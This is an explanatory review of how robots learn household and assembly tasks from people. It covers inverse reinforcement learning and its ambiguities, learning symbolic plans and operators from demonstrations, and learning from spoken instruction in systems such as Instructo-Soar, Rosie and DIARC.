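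Older children copy even steps they can see are useless. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing to release the reward, and then used it to get the reward out through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When it was transparent, so they could see that the first step did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step but the children still copied it. Psychologists call this copying of useless steps overimitation.

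A robot that pursued only the visible goal would act like the chimpanzees. Skipping the other steps saves time with a puzzle box, but some steps have a purpose that a learner cannot see. A child who copies everything when helping in the kitchen will wash their hands before touching the food, even if they won't learn about bacteria for years.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not determine the reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears if the robot watches the same teacher in sufficiently different surroundings, just as an evening with a slow drinker would separate the two remaining explanations for the cups.

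Armstrong and Mindermann describe a problem that more watching cannot solve. They suppose that the robot already knows what a person would do in every situation. It still has to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. A parent who always carries cups to the sink fits each of these descriptions:

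- The parent wants cups in the sink and acts sensibly.
- The parent wants cups anywhere but in the sink, and always chooses the worst action for achieving this.
- The parent wants nothing in particular, and carries cups to the sink regardless.

All three predict the same actions in every situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the robot can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

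When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. A program for the perverse parent is only slightly longer than one for the sensible parent, because it just adds two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

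They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how rational they are, which it cannot get from observation alone. They say people must share such assumptions, because people regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The argument implies that a robot cannot infer goals without prior assumptions, but might be able to if it starts with good ones.

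The exponential formula is one such assumption, and it can be wrong. The robot that saw two trips to the sink gives "cups in the sink" a probability of 0.99. If the parent then absent-mindedly drops one cup in the bin, the formula cuts that probability to about 0.03, because it makes such a slip almost impossible for someone who wants cups in the sink. A formula that allowed for absent-mindedness would barely lower the probability. *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* analyses mathematically how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard formulas before the robot draws false conclusions about the reward.

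The robot may also lack a feature that matters. If its features record where each cup is but not whether anyone is drinking from it, no choice of weights can express "unless someone is still drinking", and the robot would confidently settle on "cups in the sink". Abbeel and Ng show that the damage is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, so the bound guarantees little damage only when that part is small. A weighted sum is also a poor way to store prohibitions, because a large enough gain on one feature can outweigh any loss on another.

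### A robot that asks

One reply to these objections is to keep the robot uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the person and the robot as two players in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences θ, but only the person knows θ. The robot keeps a probability for each possible θ and acts to maximise the person's reward. It doesn't adopt the person's wishes as its own, so it wouldn't come to want coffee from watching someone make it every morning.

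Such a robot has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it sees a half-full cup and gives equal probability to the rules "cups go in the sink" and "cups go in the sink unless someone is still drinking". It loses 20 points for taking a drink away from someone, 5 for leaving a cup that should have gone, and 1 for asking. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 if it takes the cup and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if it leaves it, so it should ask. If nobody answers, it should leave the cup alone. If it were 99% sure that the cup should go, it would take it without asking, because the expected loss would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

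The person also has a reason to teach, because the best way to demonstrate a preference can differ from the best way to satisfy it. In the paper's example, a person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person can make two items, and the robot, after watching, can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making two staples earns the person 1.02, but a robot that expects people to do what is best for them at that moment would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they earn only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

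Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated people who steered a robot across a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In an expert demonstration, the simulated person steered the robot straight to the best area and kept it there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When the demonstration was designed to teach, the person also steered it to other valuable areas. In tests with 500 randomly generated sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations.

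Finding the best strategies for such a game takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces it by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows their own preferences. The method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. But the best strategies still assume that the person and the robot agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Another limitation is that a robot will ask about the half-full cup only if it has considered that someone might still be drinking from it.

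### Adding a missing feature in words

A person can fill that gap by telling the robot what it has overlooked. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after a spoken or typed correction. Demonstrations then set the features' weights. If someone tells a robot carrying coffee, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden this to distance from all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a wooden bowl. "Leave it, I'm still drinking" could supply the missing feature for the cups in the same way.

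The researchers first compared FLEX with other methods on seven simulated navigation problems, scored from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best). FLEX scored at least 0.91 on every problem. It scored 0.99 on the problem that needed all three kinds of edit, while ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 0.69. Having the language model rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78 in that case, and its results varied widely across the seven problems.

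Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball past objects it could damage. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers chose which preference each person would teach, so the study does not show how well people can convey their own preferences. In a separate test, the researchers combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences.

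FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to decide how broadly a correction applies. This works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would not increase the weight on a feature already included.

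## Extracting an explicit plan from a demonstration

A reward function scores situations without listing the steps that lead to a good one. Researchers who favour explicit plans want the robot to turn a demonstration into named steps, such as "open the bin" and "drop the paper in", and to store what each step requires and changes.

A person can then inspect the plan. If the robot keeps putting the good glasses in the sink, the family can find the step responsible and change it. The robot can also reorder the steps when somebody is standing in front of the sink, and reuse "open the bin" when it tidies a desk. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) adds that classical planning programs are guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, and that any plan they return is guaranteed to reach the goal. Both guarantees hold only relative to the task description the program receives, so if the description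 is wrong, the plan may be wrong too.

Supporters also hope that robots will need few demonstrations. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration, Generalization and Practice in Human-Robot Domains*, Nicolescu (2003) argues that a robot housekeeper would be of little use if its owner had to show it hundreds of times how to bring in the mail.

### Learning by watching

Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue described an early system of this kind in 1994, in *Learning by Watching*. A person assembled blocks by hand while the system watched. A robot then produced an equivalent assembly in another workspace, where the blocks started in different places. The system worked in five stages:

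1. It cut the continuous performance into units.
2. It identified the operation in each unit.
3. It worked out which operations depended on which others.
4. From these dependencies it built a hierarchical plan, which described the larger structure of the task as well as the single operations.
5. It fitted the plan to the new workspace and carried it out.

The first two stages ran in real time, while the person was still working. *人間が実演して見せる作業の実時間視覚認識とそのロボット教示への応用* (Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba, 1991), a Japanese paper on an earlier system, explains how this was possible. The researchers treated an action as a partial change in the state of the world over a stretch of time. If a block is on the table at the beginning of a stretch and on top of another block at the end, the system can record a placement, whatever path the hand took. To find where each stretch began and ended, the researchers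 defined events typical of assembly by hand, which the system detected from changes in stereo camera images.

In *Toward an Assembly Plan from Observation, Part I*, Ikeuchi and Suehiro (1994) identified assembly operations from changes in contact between objects. They assumed that every assembly step aims to bring a face of the moved object against something stationary. Their system compared the contacts before and after a step, then looked up which operation causes that change. Ikeuchi and Suehiro had prepared the list of operations in advance, so the system could recognise only the operations on it.

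Describing a step by its result lets the robot repeat it in a different layout, but loses any details of the movement that mattered. For example, a parent carrying a full cup to the sink keeps it level, but "the cup was on the table and is now in the sink" does not record this.

### Learning an operator from two demonstrations

A robot can also learn for itself what an action requires and changes. To do this, it needs a set of predicates, which are statements about objects that are true or false, such as "the cup is on the table". It then represents a situation as the set of predicates that are true in it.

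An operator describes an action with three such sets. The preconditions, pre, must be true before the robot can act. The add effects, add, become true through the action, and the delete effects, del, become false. Researchers call this a STRIPS operator, after an early planning program. If the current situation is s, the robot can use the operator when s contains everything in pre, and the next situation is

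s′ = (s − del) ∪ add.

Everything not specified in the operator stays as it was. Most planning programs today read operators in a standard notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

Suppose a parent picks up a red cup on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. The robot uses the variable c to stand for whichever cup the parent picks up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | hand empty, c on table, c red, lamp on | holding c, c red, lamp on |
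| Tuesday | hand empty, c on table, c blue, lamp on | holding c, c blue, lamp on |

Write s₀ for the situation before the action and s₁ for the one after it. A simple learning rule takes what all the demonstrations have in common:

- pre = whatever is in s₀ every time
- add = whatever is in s₁ but not in s₀ every time
- del = whatever is in s₀ but not in s₁ every time

The add effect is "holding c", and the delete effects are "hand empty" and "c on table". The preconditions are "hand empty", "c on table" and "lamp on". "Red" is no longer a precondition because the second cup was blue, but "lamp on" still is, because the lamp was on every time someone picked up a cup. A robot with this operator will not pick up a cup while the lamp is off. If it also has an operator for switching the lamp on, it will switch the lamp on first.

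One demonstration with the lamp off would remove the condition, but a robot that finds cups with a camera may need the light. The robot cannot tell from the two recordings whether the action needs a condition or the condition just happened to hold both times.

Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with a real robot in *SymSkill*. A demonstrator spent about five minutes moving a banana, a block and a pan lid between two plates, a pan and a dish rack. From this, their system learned an operator for picking something up from the red plate. One of its preconditions is that something must be on the white plate, because something always was during the demonstration. They present this as a sign that the system learns from the data instead of relying on general assumptions, but the precondition would also needlessly stop the robot from using the operator when the white plate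 is empty.

Another of their operators, for taking something out of the pan, requires the lid to be on the dish rack. The action actually needs the pan to be uncovered, but in the demonstrations the lid always went to the rack. If the lid were on the table instead, the operator would not apply even though the pan was open.

### Which steps have to come first

A demonstration shows the steps in a particular order, much of which is arbitrary. For example, the parent might carry the cup to the sink, open the bin, drop the paper in and close the bin. The robot can use the operators to decide which parts of this order to keep.

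Opening the bin adds "bin open", and dropping the paper in requires "bin open", so the robot keeps those steps in that order. In general, it keeps step a before step b if something in add(a) is also in pre(b). Carrying the cup to the sink adds "cup in sink", which no other step requires, so the robot can do it at any time.

The robot also has to check whether one step would remove a condition that another step needs. Closing the bin deletes "bin open", so the robot has to put the paper in before closing it. Of the 24 possible orders for the four steps, only four pass both checks, with the cup first, second, third or last.

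The three bin steps now form a chain, and the robot can group them under a heading such as "throw away the paper". The resulting hierarchy has two top-level tasks, the cup and the paper, which can be done in either order. In *Collaborative Learning of Hierarchical Task Networks from Demonstration and Instruction* (Mohseni-Kabir, 2015), the person and the robot build such a hierarchy together from one or more examples, and either can start an exchange. Some of the systems that Lagomarsino and colleagues review store the order as a graph of which action must precede which. Others also record how long each action takes and which actions overlap, which a robot needs to know for two-handed work.

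This method of finding order fails for steps whose effects the robot cannot represent. If the robot has no predicate for clean hands, then in its model, washing hands before preparing food changes nothing and no later step depends on it. A planner that looks for the shortest way to the goal would leave the washing out.

### Several demonstrations and practice

In *Extraction of essential interactions through multiple observations of human demonstrations*, Ogawara, Takamatsu and colleagues argue that a robot without prior knowledge of a task cannot tell from a single demonstration which interactions were essential. They therefore have the robot watch several demonstrations.

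Nicolescu's experiments show what happens with only one. Her wheeled robot followed the teacher through the task. It already had a set of behaviours, such as approaching a coloured target or picking up a box, and each behaviour had a goal. During the demonstration the robot noted when each goal became true. Then it linked the behaviours into a network with three kinds of precondition:

- A permanent precondition has to stay true while the next behaviour runs. The robot must keep hold of the box while it passes through a gate.
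- An enabling precondition has to be true when the next behaviour starts, but may end soon afterwards.
- An ordering precondition only has to have been met at some earlier point.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a box, carry it through a gate formed by two targets, drop it at another target and return. Two other targets were placed nearby as distractions. The teacher signalled which moments mattered, and the robot learned the task correctly in nine of ten demonstrations.

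Nicolescu found that without such signals, the robot treated everything it detected as part of the task. If it happened to pass a target on the way, it would go there every time. Teaching was also harder for newcomers. A user with no background in programming or robotics succeeded in one of five attempts, and one who knew robotics but not this robot succeeded in three. The robot misidentified colours, and the users had trouble keeping it behind them.

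Her remedy compares demonstrations by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appear in both in the same order. Suppose the robot records these two evenings:

- cup to sink, move chair, paper to bin, wipe table
- cup to sink, paper to bin, switch off radio, wipe table

The longest common subsequence is "cup to sink, paper to bin, wipe table". A computer finds it by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i steps of one evening and the first j steps of the other, with L equal to 0 when either list is empty. Then

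L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if step i of the first evening is the same as step j of the second, and otherwise

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The last entry is 3, and tracing back through the table recovers the three steps. The robot merges these steps into one network. It keeps the other steps as alternative branches, because it may have failed to see a step that is missing from one recording. After the cup, it may therefore either move the chair or go straight to the paper. *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?* (2007) describes Nicolescu and Matarić's 2003 version of the method as generalising over the topology of the graph, meaning how the steps connect.

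To settle which branches belong in the plan, the robot practises while the teacher watches. The teacher can point out an unnecessary step or add one that the robot missed. Without this feedback, the robot would need more demonstrations.

The method works less well when the teacher varies the order. If the teacher does "cup, paper" one evening and "paper, cup" another, the longest sequence the two demonstrations share is a single step, even though the variation is good evidence that either order will do. A robot with operators would infer that neither step depends on the other.

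### Learning rules from right and wrong examples

A robot that compares correct performances learns what they have in common, but never sees what would count as a mistake. Inductive logic programming uses incorrect examples too. It searches for logical rules that, together with what the robot already knows, imply every correct example and none of the incorrect ones. With B for the background knowledge, H for the learned rules and ⊨ for "implies", the rules must satisfy

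B ∪ H ⊨ e for every correct example e, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every incorrect one.

In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used an existing program called Popper to try to learn the rules of a simulated building task. Each tower on a three-by-three grid had to have stone at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood. One tower had to stand in the centre and the others directly beside it. Incorrect examples showed, for instance, a stone block on top of a glass one.

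The system learned three rules in turn and added each to its background knowledge before starting on the next. The first stated which material belongs at which level, the second what counts as a tower, and the third where towers may stand. The second rule has two parts:

- A single block is a tower starting at level z if its material belongs at level z.
- A longer list of blocks is a tower starting at level z if its first block belongs at level z and the remaining blocks are a tower starting one level higher.

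The training towers had two or three blocks, but this rule works for towers of any height. Given stone, brick, glass and wood, it checks the stone at level 1 and then applies itself to the other three from level 2. This repeats until only the wood is left, which the first part of the rule covers. The tests required towers of two, three and four blocks, built from unfamiliar blocks on squares that had been closed during training. No training example had shown where wood goes, so the researchers supplied that fact directly. They note that a spoken instruction could have supplied it just as well.

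The system needed 243 examples on average to solve every test and match the correct rules exactly. Of these, 166 were for learning the concept of a tower. When the researchers chose the examples by hand, 77 were enough. One demonstration can provide several examples, so fewer demonstrations can be enough. Learning and planning together took a few seconds per task on an ordinary processor.

With fewer examples, the robot sometimes reached the goal using incorrect rules. Anyone who can read the notation can spot the errors by comparing the rules, without waiting for the robot to go wrong.

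The experiment was easy in other ways. A program generated the examples from the correct rules, and no camera was involved. Borys and Stepanova chose the three rules to be learned, the predicates available for each, the limits on the form of a rule, and the overall goal. They say that Popper cannot work directly with continuous measurements, and that it may not find a solution in a reasonable time if the background knowledge is too large.

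### Where the predicates come from

Critics of explicit plans object that somebody has to supply the predicates. A missing predicate causes the same problem as a missing feature in a reward function, because the robot cannot learn a condition it has no way to express.

The robot also has to decide from its sensors whether each predicate is true, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it misses a true predicate 2% of the time. If it keeps only the conditions that held in every demonstration, it will keep a real precondition through ten demonstrations with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, and through fifty with probability 0.36. It will keep an accidental condition, such as a lamp that is on four evenings out of five, through ten demonstrations with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. More demonstrations therefore remove accidental conditions, but gradually remove real ones too. The robot could instead keep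 whatever held in at least 90% of the demonstrations. It would then usually keep the real preconditions, along with a lamp that is on 95% of the time.

One reply is to derive the predicates from what the robot can do. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) starts with a robot that already has a set of skills. To plan with them, the robot only needs to know the situations where each skill can start and those where it may end. If "drop the paper in" can start in every situation where "open the bin" may end, the robot can open the bin and then drop the paper in. Each symbol stands for such a set of situations, so the robot gets the distinctions its skills require and no others. But someone has to provide the skills. Shao and colleagues class this among methods that also need recordings labelled with the skill in use, and they consider the labelling tedious.

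### Predicates from movement

SymSkill learns predicates, operators and skills together from unsegmented, unlabelled recordings. It first cuts each recording wherever an object starts or stops moving. The gripper travels towards an object before the object moves, and then the two move together, usually relative to something stationary, as when a cup goes into a sink. A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures, identifies the stationary object from a few frames.

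The system then collects the positions of the cup relative to the sink and fits a normal distribution to them, with another for the cup's orientation. The resulting predicate is true when

d_pos ≤ ε_pos and d_ori ≤ ε_ori,

where the two d's measure how far the cup's current position and orientation are from the average, in units that reflect how much the demonstrations varied, and the two ε's are fixed limits. "Cup in sink" therefore means roughly that the cup is where cups ended up in the demonstrations.

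The operators come from comparing the situations before and after each movement. Each operator also lists conditions that must hold throughout, such as keeping hold of the cup. The robot monitors these conditions as it works and makes a new plan from the current situation if a condition fails. Each operator has its own movement skill, which steers the gripper towards the same end point from wherever it starts, restoring some of what a purely symbolic description of the step leaves out.

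Shao and colleagues tested the system on 12 short tasks in a simulated kitchen, with five to ten demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 65% without monitoring for failed steps and replanning. Success rates ranged from 100% on seven tasks to 20% on moving something from the counter to the stove. The arm often collided with tall containers.

The researchers also gave the simulated robot a longer task, which was to take cheese out of a cupboard, put it on the counter and close the door. No demonstration showed the whole sequence. The operator for taking things out of the cupboard had "door open" as a precondition, so the planner put opening the door first, and the robot chained six skills together. In a run with the physical arm, somebody put the lid back on the pan while the robot was working, and the robot replanned and finished the task. The researchers describe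 runs like this one for the physical arm but give no success rate.

These results do not settle the objection about noisy perception. On the physical robot, a motion-capture system tracked every object while the robot learned the predicates. People also assigned each object a type in advance and stated the goals in terms of the learned predicates. The method assumes that only one object moves with the gripper at a time, which would not hold for a parent carrying two cups.

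### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

Kamale and Berenson have a vision-language model write the predicates. Their system receives one demonstration (images and object positions), a short task description, and lists of the objects and of action names such as "pick up". The model must infer what each action requires and changes, and write the whole problem in PDDL. Because the model often makes mistakes, the system checks its output in two stages.

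The first stage comes before the robot moves. A parser looks for errors in the notation, and a planning program tries to solve the problem. Something is wrong if the program finds no plan, or if it returns an empty one, which means the goal was already true at the start. The model then compares its description of the starting situation with the first image, and the plan with the task description. After each failed check, the model receives the error and makes a small correction.

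In the second stage, the robot carries out the plan in simulation. If an action fails, the model is told which one and revises the description. Otherwise, the system matches each of the robot's movements to the most similar stretch of the demonstration and checks whether the preconditions and effects are the same in both. The model cannot evaluate every predicate from images alone, so it can also measure the distance between objects or look up whether a predicate was true earlier.

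A robot might need a predicate that no camera image shows. In one of the test tasks, the robot has to unscrew an engine's oil cap, pour in oil and screw the cap back on. The cap is fastened at the beginning and at the end, so the goal "cap fastened" is already met before the robot acts. The model has to come up with something like "cap has been opened once". A household robot would need a similar predicate to water the plants, since a watered plant may look just like a dry one.

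Across six simulated tasks with ten trials each, the system produced plans that matched the demonstration 93.3% of the time. The best alternative, the same model asked to reason and then write the list of actions directly, did so 78.3% of the time. The difference was nine trials out of 60, eight of them from two tasks, changing an oil filter and changing the oil. Both methods were always right on the two easiest tasks. The checks raised the share of matching plans from 55% on the model's first attempt to 76.7% after the first stage and 93.3% after the second.

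Corrections can also make the description worse. On the longest task, with 37 actions, the planner found a plan in every trial after the first stage but in only nine out of ten after the second. Kamale and Berenson warn that the model may misjudge a predicate and introduce an error into a correct description. The description also covers only the demonstrated task, so the robot gets a plan it can inspect but not yet operators it can reuse for other tasks.

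### Whether people can read invented predicates

Predicates that a computer invents may lack the clarity that made explicit plans attractive. Borys and Stepanova discuss two recent systems that differ in how easy their predicates are to interpret. In IVNTR, a symbolic program proposes predicates and neural networks learn what they mean, but its designers say the physical meaning is hard to interpret. VisualPredicator writes each predicate as a short computer program that queries a vision-language model. People can read these programs, but the model's answers can be unreliable for complex concepts, such as whether a jug is full.

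Borys and Stepanova suggest building complex predicates from simple ones that a vision-language model can evaluate more reliably, and combining the model's confidence in each. They have not yet connected their system to a camera. Kamale and Berenson write that when planning with predicates learned from robot data fails, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in a predicate, in how the robot evaluates it, or in the order of the actions.

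Predicates that people can read may still omit a distinction that matters. SymSkill's predicates describe where things are relative to one another, so they cannot distinguish the lodger's envelope on the table from rubbish on the table. A vision-language model could use general knowledge about ownership to propose the predicate "belongs to someone", but if the demonstration involves only rubbish, every check passes without it. A person who reads the operator for throwing away paper can see that it has no condition about ownership and add one, provided the robot can find out whose envelope it is.

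## Learning a task by being told

A family that can't read a robot's operators can still correct them by talking to the robot. "The lamp doesn't matter" removes an accidental condition for picking up a cup, and "leave the cup if someone is still drinking" adds an exception that the demonstrations didn't include. "The cups belong in the sink" states the goal.

Speech can also cover situations that haven't arisen yet, whereas a demonstration can cover one only if somebody sets it up. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) reports on a student learning to use a flight simulator. Of the 508 instructions the student received, 119 (23%) concerned hypothetical situations.

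But a single instruction can also mislead. In an example from Huffman and Laird, a robot asks how to block open an office door, and the instructor tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. If the robot memorises this, it will look for a red block every time. The object doesn't need to be red or a block, but it does need to be heavy enough to hold the door, which the instructor never mentioned. The robot can only work this out if it already knows something about doors and weight.

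### A lesson in picking up a block

Huffman and Laird built a program, Instructo-Soar, that fills such gaps by explaining each instruction to itself. It runs in Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed design of memories, reasoning and control within which a robot's knowledge is stored and used. The program controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It could already move to a table, open and close its hand, and position its arm, and it could predict many of the effects of these actions. It did not know what "pick up" meant. The lesson went as follows:

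1. The instructor says "Pick up the red block." The program finds no action that matches, so it creates a new one that applies to a single object, and asks for instructions.
2. The instructor tells it to move to the yellow table, and it does. Next, it has to move its arm above the block, but the arm is too low and it doesn't know what to do. The instructor says "Move up."
3. The instructor tells it to move down, close the hand and move up again. The program carries out each instruction and records it together with its place in the lesson.
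4. The instructor says that the task is finished. The program guesses that everything that has changed since the start is part of the goal: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and the block and the hand are in the air. It asks the instructor to check this list. The instructor can reply that the robot need not be at the yellow table.
5. The program goes back over the lesson in simulation and tries to explain why each step helped.

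The program learns by rote until the last stage. When it receives the instruction "Move to the yellow table", it has no description yet of what picking something up should achieve or which steps will follow, so it can't explain the instruction. If the lesson stopped after stage 4, the robot could pick up the same block from the same starting position, but no other block.

To explain an instruction, the program imagines the situation in which it received it, simulates the step and then the rest of the task, and checks whether it reaches the goal. If it does, the program traces which facts about the situation were necessary and discards the others. For "Move to the yellow table", the result is roughly this rule:

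If the goal is to pick up a small object, the object is on a table, and the hand is open, move to that table.

The rule leaves out the table's colour because it played no part in the success. It includes "small", although the instructor never mentioned size, because the program stores the fact that the hand can only grasp small objects. With a rule like this for every step, the robot can pick up a green block too. It can also start partway through the task, or adapt if another robot takes the block.

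Explaining the whole lesson at once took about 11 seconds, during which the robot did nothing else. Another version of the program explained one step on each later attempt. It had to start with the last step, because only that one leads directly to the goal, and work back to the first. This cut the longest pause to about two seconds, but a lesson of N steps now took N attempts to generalise.

An instructor can shorten this by grouping the steps. If a task has N steps divided evenly among H levels, the program needs H × N^(1/H) attempts. For 16 steps arranged as four subtasks of four steps each, it needs 2 × 4 = 8 attempts instead of 16. Huffman and Laird tried this with a nine-step task, moving one block to the left of another. The program needed nine attempts when they taught the steps as a single list, and six when they taught them in groups.

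### When the explanation fails

Sometimes the simulation does not reach the goal because the program lacks some piece of knowledge. It then does one of four things, depending on the kind of instruction and its place in the conversation:

- It waits if it expects to learn the missing piece later, as in the lesson about the block.
- It guesses if only one action could be responsible. When the instructor says, "To turn on the light, push the red button", the program guesses that pushing the button turns on the light. It then proposes conditions for this, such as the light being off. It overlooks the button's colour, so the instructor has to add that the button must be red.
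- It asks. If the instructor says "Never grasp green blocks", the program simulates grasping one, finds nothing wrong with the result, and asks why.
- It gives up on an explanation and generalises from simple clues, such as how the objects in the instruction relate to the object in the goal. It then asks the instructor to check the rule.

The answer to a "why" question affects how much the program learns. If the instructor just says "Trust me", the program learns to avoid holding green blocks. If the instructor says that green blocks are explosive, the program can use its existing knowledge about explosions, and it learns to avoid grasping anything explosive. If it is later told that blue blocks are explosive, it will avoid those too.

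Huffman and Laird tested what happens without background knowledge by removing the program's knowledge of side effects, including the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The program could no longer explain the lesson, so it relied on simple clues. Its new rule for moving to the table applied only to blocks, but to all of them, including those too large to grasp.

In their largest test, a series of 100 instructions, the program learned about 4,700 internal rules. But the simulated robot perceived everything in the room without error, and nothing else in its world moved. The program also couldn't recover from wrong or incomplete teaching. For example, an instructor couldn't say "Never grasp red blocks" and later allow the ones with safety signs, even though speech should be good at conveying exceptions. Huffman and Laird describe a newer version that can correct some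 overgeneral rules.

The program also cannot learn to dance. It defines a task by what changes in the world and uses that change to recognise when it has finished, but a dance leaves the room as it was.

### Rosie, which learns goals and procedures

Rosie, a later program from Laird's group, can learn both tasks that have a goal and tasks that are a series of steps. It also runs in Soar, and has controlled a tabletop arm and two kinds of mobile robot. Laird, Mohan and colleagues say in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that it can learn over forty simple games and puzzles, although they put the number at over 30 elsewhere in the same chapter. It can also learn to store, fetch and deliver things, and to do simple cooking tasks. They call it interactive task learning when a robot learns a new task from scratch while working on it with an instructor.

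To learn a game, Rosie needs the starting position, the legal moves and the conditions for winning. It then searches for a solution itself, so an instructor can teach a puzzle without knowing the answer. If the instructor uses an unfamiliar word, Rosie asks about it. In Sudoku, the instructor might explain that a square is "empty" if it does not contain a value. Rosie can apply what it learns to other games, so it can use "three in a row" from tic-tac-toe in Connect-3.

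Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, describe how Rosie learns to throw something away. The instructor says "Discard the soda", Rosie asks for the goal, and the instructor replies that the soda should be in the garbage. Rosie searches for a way to achieve this, fails to find the first step, and asks what to do next. After the instructor tells it to pick up the soda, Rosie works out for itself that it should go to the garbage and put the soda in.

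The soda appears in both the command and the goal, so Rosie treats it as a slot that any object can fill. The garbage appears only in the goal, so Rosie treats it as part of what "discard" means. Because Rosie has learned the goal, it can add a step to look for the garbage if the garbage is out of sight the next time.

A tour of an office building has no such goal. The instructor has Rosie go to the main office, announce it, go to the copy room, and say that people can print there. Nothing in the building has changed afterwards, so no description of the final situation would tell Rosie what to do. It therefore has to store the steps themselves. To decide what to store, it goes back over each task after finishing it:

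1. It takes the last step and recalls the situation in which it began that step.
2. It simulates the step and searches for a way from there to the goal, using the rules it has learned so far.
3. If it finds one, it works out which facts made this possible and stores a rule for taking the step whenever they hold.
4. If it finds none, or if the task has no goal, it adds the step to the beginning of a fixed list of things to do.
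5. It moves to the previous step and repeats the process.

This produces a list of four steps for the tour and flexible rules for "discard". Some tasks produce a mixture. Mininger and Laird removed Rosie's knowledge that picking something up results in holding it, then taught it to deliver a package to David. Rosie could explain why it had to find David and give him the package, so it learned rules for those steps. It couldn't explain why it had to pick up the package, so it stored that as a fixed first step. It could still plan around that step. If someone asked it to deliver a soda and there was none in the room, it would first look for one.

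Mininger and Laird illustrate this with examples from a simulated office and do not report success rates. In 2018, Rosie couldn't learn loops or steps that depend on a condition, so it couldn't learn that "store" means putting milk in the fridge and cereal in the pantry. The instructor couldn't correct a procedure after teaching it. Rosie could learn new combinations of the movements it already had, but not new movements.

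### A word the robot has never heard

Rosie and Instructo-Soar receive words as text, but a robot that listens to speech may not recognise an unfamiliar word as a word. In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) changed most parts of the cognitive architecture DIARC so that a robot could learn such a word from a single explanation, which they call one-shot learning.

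In one example, a person says, "Pick up the knife by the handle." The robot says "OK" and tries, but it doesn't know what a handle is, so it asks, "But what is a handle?" The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." When the person repeats the original request, the robot picks up the knife by its handle.

Each part of the system does something different with the new word:

| Component | What it does |
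|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Finds no similar sound in its memory, so it stores this one under the label UT1 ("unknown token 1") |
| Parser | Infers from the rest of the sentence that UT1 is a noun and names a part of the knife |
| Vision system | Cannot find UT1 at first; after the explanation, it looks for the orange part of the knife |
| Action manager | Asks the vision system for a place to grip on that part, and reports a failure if there is none |
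| Speech output | Plays back the person's own recording of "handle", because the robot can't pronounce UT1 |

The robot can learn a new action in a similar way. When a person says "I will teach you how to do a squat", the action manager records the instructions that follow: raise your hands, crouch, stand up, lower your hands. When the person says that this is how to do a squat, the action manager saves the instructions as a script under the new word. Because DIARC adds new knowledge without changing what is already there, one robot can pass the script to another.

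Scheutz and colleagues report that both demonstrations worked nearly every time once the robot had learned the word, but they warn that one explanation does not give a robot the general concept of a handle. "The orange part" describes the handle of this knife but not those of most others, so the robot needs more examples or more explanation to learn what handles have in common.

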